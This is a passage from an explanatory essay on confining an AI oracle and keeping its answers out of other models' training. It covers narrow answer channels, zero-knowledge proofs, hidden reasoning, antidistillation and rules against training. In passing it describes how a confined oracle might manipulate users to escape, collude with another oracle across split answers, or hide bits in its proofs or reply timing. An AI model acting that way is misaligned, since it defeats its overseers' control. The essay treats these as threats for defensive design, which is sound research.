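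The most important difference for the confinement scheme is that a student's outputs don't have to be checked. A student trained on checked proofs can use the same skills to write unverified software, give advice or operate a computer. In OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries, skills carried over from defensive security tasks to attacks, though the student in that comparison learned from much more than checked answers.

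The fourth premise requires only that the student lack the oracle's restrictions. Almost any general-purpose model will lack them, since few customers would pay for one that could output only checked answers. A specialized prover that writes only Lean is a partial exception, because its proofs are of little use until Lean accepts them. A less controlled student is not necessarily more dangerous than the oracle, since it will usually be less capable and need not share any bad goals the oracle has.

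## Ways to keep the answers out of training, and what each costs

An operator who wants to keep a confined oracle's answers out of other models can release less, make the answers harder to learn from, or forbid people to train on them. The table lists the main measures, roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Measure | What people receive | What a student could still learn | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
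| Narrow channel | A verdict, or a choice from a short list | Very little per answer | Any answer nobody thought of in advance |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Assurance that a proof exists | That the theorem is provable | The argument |
| Withheld method | A conclusion and some advice | That a method exists | The means to check the conclusion |
| Hidden or altered reasoning | The answer and some explanation | Whatever the answer itself teaches | Insight into how the system reached it |
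| Rules against training | Everything | Everything, if somebody breaks the rules | Some freedom to share and reuse it |

### Narrow channels

If an oracle must choose from a list of *m* answers, each choice carries at most log₂ *m* bits, which is one bit for a yes or no and five for a choice from 32 answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a low-bandwidth oracle. They want to stop the AI from manipulating its users, so the list contains only answers that could not help it escape. For example, people might ask which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, fund the oracle's choice alongside a random one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

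People can limit the confined AI to choosing a project from a list they wrote. A student model trained on its answers then learns almost nothing, because each answer is only the name of a project. But people can't get a new proof, drug or program this way, because they would have to put it on the list first.

Users would be tempted to get around the limit by combining answers. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, people are sure a message is safe only if it is no longer than five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs ten bits. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but they might collude on halves that are harmless separately and dangerous together, so people should check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. The total also matters more than the size of each answer when the answers are used for training. Still, 10,000 five-bit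 answers contain only 50,000 bits, about as much as two pages of plain text.

Preventing manipulation doesn't always limit what a student model can learn. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only on the rare occasions when an automated system hides its answer from people and scores it. Otherwise, the operator switches the oracle off before anyone reads the answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its answers can be any length, which makes them as useful for training as any other oracle's.

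An interactive-proof oracle releases only a checker's verdict. Inside the box, the AI answers the checker's questions, which are random so that the AI can't predict them. A theorem in complexity theory shows that a fast checker can use such an exchange to confirm the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that would take. This includes many questions for which nobody knows a short certificate.

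By asking enough questions, people can extract a whole solution from such verdicts. In the earlier puzzle, a valid colouring of the numbers 1 to 4 never gives *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* the same colour. Four questions are enough to find one:

| Is there a valid colouring in which... | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 is red? | Yes |
| 1 and 2 are red? | No |
| 1 is red, 2 is blue and 3 is red? | No |
| 1 is red, 2 and 3 are blue and 4 is red? | Yes |

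People could extract a Lean proof from the oracle's verdicts, one bit at a time, by asking for the shortest proof and, if there are several, the first in alphabetical order. The AI then has no choice about which proof to give, so it can't hide a message in it. A proof of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take about 8,000 verdicts. A student model can train on the assembled proof as if the oracle had released it whole, so an operator who wants to prevent this must limit the number of related questions.

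The operator also has to control when the reply is released. If the AI can choose any of 1,024 seconds in which to reply, the delay carries another ten bits of information. Releasing the reply at a fixed time removes those bits.

Even a single verdict on whether a statement is true can help other developers a little. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, so a system like it could use the verdict to skip one of the two. Believing that a problem can be solved may also help. In 1939, the student George Dantzig solved two famous unsolved statistics problems that he had copied from the blackboard and mistaken for homework.

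### Proving a theorem without revealing the proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice has coloured a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ, and she wants to convince Bob without showing him the colouring. The map has five countries, A to E, and seven borders: A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D, C–E and D–E. Alice swaps the colours at random (all the reds might become green) and seals each country's colour in an envelope. Bob picks a border, and she opens the envelopes for the two countries that share it. Then she swaps the colours again for the next round.

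| Round | Sealed colours of A, B, C, D, E | Bob's choice | Bob sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, blue, green, red, blue | A–C | red, green |
| 2 | green, red, blue, green, red | B–D | red, green |
| 3 | blue, red, green, blue, red | D–E | blue, red |

Bob always sees two different colours, chosen at random. He could have produced the same record alone by picking random pairs, so he learns nothing from it about Alice's colouring. If she doesn't have a valid colouring, at least one border is wrong, and Bob has at least a 1/7 chance of finding it in each round. Her chance of passing 100 rounds is at most $(6/7)^{100}$, or about one in five million.

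This map is easy to colour, but large maps can be extremely hard. A computer can translate a claim such as "this theorem has a Lean proof of at most 10,000 characters, which the kernel can check within a minute" into a huge map that has a valid colouring only if the claim is true. An operator with the proof can work out the colouring and play Alice's part, using cryptography instead of envelopes. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that any checkable proof has a zero-knowledge version. Practical systems use much more efficient methods than colouring maps.

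The public and any student model would learn only that the theorem has a proof within those limits. Mathematicians wouldn't see the argument itself, which is usually what they want most. A zero-knowledge proof that a good program exists is even less satisfying, because it doesn't let anyone run the program.

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had designed a quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies among other things. The algorithm needs 1,175 error-corrected qubits, less than a twentieth of earlier estimates. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that such a proof lets others verify these findings "without providing a roadmap for bad actors".

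The plan went badly. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's proof software to forge a proof of an even better result. According to Bischoff, the bugs even allowed the software to certify an algorithm that had none of the logical operations it needed. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims held up. But formal proof is attractive largely because its checker can be small and simple, and zero-knowledge software adds a lot of code that people have to trust. Bischoff reports that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Other researchers had learned from Google's announcement that such an algorithm existed and how efficient it was, which gave them a strong reason to look for it.

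### When checking needs an outside source

A confined AI might design a drug whose structure its operator wants to keep secret, but somebody has to test the drug in a laboratory to check that it works. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies proofs that depend on an outside source, which could be a laboratory, a doctor or the web. The paper's term for this source is "oracle", which here does not mean a confined AI.

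Zero knowledge is provably impossible in some cases in this setting. In one example, there are $2^m$ possible molecules and *m* tests, and every result is an independent coin flip. Any particular molecule passes all the tests with probability $2^{-m}$. An honest prover knows a molecule that passes them all, while a cheat picks one at random and invents its results. Their messages are equally convincing, so the verifier can catch the cheat only by ordering tests on the molecule, which requires knowing which molecule it is. A protocol that reliably catches cheats must therefore also reveal an honest prover's molecule.

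The result holds even if the verifier can take far longer than the original computation, and even if the verifier may learn part of the secret. It also applies to debate, a proposed way to oversee AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

Signatures solve the problem. When someone asks the laboratory about a molecule *q*, it returns the result *a* with a digital signature σ on both:

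$\hat f(q) = (a, \sigma)$.

The prover can then show, in zero knowledge, that it has a molecule and laboratory-signed results in which the molecule passes. The verifier needs only the laboratory's public key and never contacts the laboratory about the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation of this kind, given a standard cryptographic assumption. Everyone has to trust the laboratory to sign only real results. The laboratory also sees the molecule, so it could train a model on the design.

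None of this affects formal proofs in mathematics, because a computer can check them without an outside source.

### Announcing a result and withholding the method

An operator can also reveal a conclusion without proof. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

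A student model learns little from the statement except that some attack exists. People can still use it, because it includes an assurance that the weaknesses don't affect newer US standards and a call to switch to them. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027.

The public can't check any of this and has to trust the companies and the government. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. A zero-knowledge proof could have replaced some of that trust, but the companies would have had to specify what their attacks can do, which might help attackers.

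The companies withheld their methods to protect the public from attackers, but did not say whether they will keep the findings out of their own training data. They are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also warn that other laboratories are advancing, so secrecy may only give people more time to switch.

Sharing the method with approved users is less strict. They get the full answer, but each of them could leak it or train on it. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a similar conflict for AI companies, which have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

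### Hiding or altering the reasoning

A company that sells a model has to release the model's answers, but it can hide the reasoning behind them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that attacks trying to extract its newest model's reasoning from an earlier request succeed 0.2% of the time, down from 54%, and attacks on the current request succeed 0.9% of the time, down from 22.9% (webindia123, *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation*, 2026). The company also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over suspected distillation.

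Part of the improvement comes from software around the model. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, explains that if a user edits an earlier message, the system drops the reasoning that followed it. Another program checks the instructions the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. OpenAI's tests measure how often attackers extract the reasoning, so they don't show how much a student model could learn from the answers alone.

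O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it, because it is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. This matters less for a confined oracle that only answers questions. Its users can trust a checked proof without seeing the reasoning, but they may need the reasoning to understand the proof.

Antidistillation methods go further and alter the released text so that students learn less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this as the teacher chooses each token. Let ℓ(θ) be a student's error on some task. One small training step on a token *y* changes that error by roughly η Δ(*y*), where η is the size of the step and

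$\Delta(y) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(y)$.

If Δ(*y*) is positive, learning *y* makes the student worse. The teacher doesn't know who will train on its output, so it estimates Δ with a stand-in student. Leaving out a setting for randomness, it then picks *y* with probability proportional to

$p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(y)}$,

where λ controls how much it favours harmful tokens. Suppose the teacher would write "so" 60% of the time and "hence" 40%, with Δ equal to −0.5 and +0.5. With λ = 1, it writes "so" 36% of the time and "hence" 64%. A reader would hardly notice.

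The teacher's accuracy falls as λ increases, so the paper compares this method with simply making the teacher's choices more random. On two sets of mathematics problems, antidistillation did much more damage to the students for the same loss of teacher accuracy.

A student's owner may get around a defence by spotting altered text and discarding it, so *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) takes detectability into account. *The Distillation Game* reports that students that adapt to a defence recover substantially more ability than ordinary tests suggest. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences look effective straight after distillation but fail once the student goes through reinforcement learning.

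### Why formal proofs are hard to mark

An operator might instead let students learn from the answers but mark the text, so that it can later tell which models trained on it. For example, it could secretly prefer one of two equally good phrasings in 100 kinds of sentence. A model that never saw the text would match about 50 of these preferences by chance, and would match 65 or more only about 0.18% of the time. A suspect model that matches 65 is therefore fairly likely to have trained on the text if it is the only one tested, but an operator who tests 1,000 innocent models should expect about two false alarms.

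*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites whole reasoning traces, either to hinder student models trained on them or to leave a mark. According to the paper, free text offers far more room for such changes than the simple labels that earlier methods altered. A 1,000-word explanation with a free choice between two wordings in every ten words could carry 100 bits.

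A formal proof also gives its author some choices, but most of them are easy to erase. The two earlier proofs of `chain` use different names, and one has an extra step. If software substitutes the extra step into the last line, both become the same expression apart from a name:

```
fun p => g (f p)
```

The checker that lets people trust an oracle's proofs also makes it easier to remove the marks from them. A student's owner can rename every variable and shorten the steps, as ProofOptimizer does, then run the checker, Lean, to make sure the proof still works. Rewriting an explanation is riskier because no such check exists.

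Marks in the argument itself, such as an unusual choice of lemma, would survive this kind of cleaning better. But a proof offers fewer such choices, and the operator might have to pick a worse proof to leave a mark. Antidistillation has the same limits. An operator could release whichever valid proofs seem least helpful to a student model, but outsiders could rewrite them, and a hard theorem may have only one known proof.

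### Rules against training

The loosest measure is to publish everything and forbid people to train on it. Many AI companies already have such a ban in their terms of use, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that adversarial distillation often violates those terms. It also warns that distillers are hard to detect because they use methods that honest customers use too.

Terms of use bind only the people who accept them. Someone who finds a proof in a journal or public repository may not have accepted any, and copyright generally protects a proof's wording but not its mathematics. To enforce its terms, an operator would probably have to keep the answers off the open web, where most mathematicians would look for them.

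The operator can also promise not to train its own models on the oracle's output. People would lose little, and if the operator kept its promise, its next model would learn nothing directly from the answers. To keep it, the operator would have to recognize those answers in all its later data. It could easily remove exact copies of a proof, but it would struggle to find a shortened version, a textbook chapter about the proof or a new proof that borrows its main lemma. If the oracle's work became important, removing everything that built on it would remove a lot of ordinary mathematics. The operator could also still run the oracle's code to make training faster, because a ban on training wouldn't prevent that.

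In November 2026, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposed a broader rule that laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Brinton is mainly concerned about secrecy and the AI race, and estimates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September. The rule would stop a developer from using a confined oracle to generate training data or speed up its code, but also from using it for safety research. Developers might even release a dangerous model just to be able to use it, and outsiders could still train on any published answers.

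*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests requiring any laboratory that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at other laboratories. This would reduce the advantage of keeping models secret, but it would also make it harder to keep the answers out of training, because competitors could ask the oracle their own questions.

Somebody has to check that companies follow all these rules. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, discusses laws relevant to internal use, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Regulators could ask for a statement about training data under laws like these, but a statement would not verify compliance the way an audit would.

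Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about outside auditing is premature, because companies rarely make standardized safety claims that auditors could confirm or refute. The claim "We did not train on this system's output" is much more precise than a claim that a model will stay under human control, but to check it, an auditor would need complete records of the company's data, including where each piece came from.

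Cryptography could help a little. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to prove which model produced a response, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives their overhead as 70 to 95 times. They also can't show that a company didn't use another model for other work. Chiesa and colleagues mention existing zero-knowledge proofs of training, which could in principle tie a model to a particular dataset without publishing either. Somebody would still have to decide whether the dataset contained rewritten versions of an oracle's proofs.

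### Is a useful answer always good training data?

The drawbacks of these measures suggest that whatever makes an answer useful to people also makes it useful to a student model. An explained proof, for example, shows mathematicians why a theorem is true and how to use the argument elsewhere, and a student model benefits from the same material. If an operator removes the explanation, the proof becomes less useful to both.

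Some bare yes-or-no verdicts are useful to people but nearly useless for training. If a railway asks whether its signalling program could ever let two trains onto the same stretch of track, a verified "no" could save lives, because the railway already has the program and only needs assurance. A model trained on that "no" would learn almost nothing. The warning about cryptography was similarly useful to people who knew nothing about the attack. Even a full answer, such as the factors of somebody's RSA key, can be valuable to people and useless for training.

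The best training examples for a student model aren't always useful to people. Few people would want to read the mostly school-level proofs in OProofs, but they helped to train a strong prover.

An operator can therefore avoid most of the problem when people need an answer only to make a decision, but this is much harder when they want a method they can study and improve. Code is an intermediate case, because people can use a program without seeing it. The operator could run the program on its own servers and sell the results, so outsiders would have only inputs and outputs to train on. These may teach their models as little as examples of RSA decryption do. But customers would have to send the operator their data and rely on it to keep the service running, and they couldn't adapt the program to their own needs.
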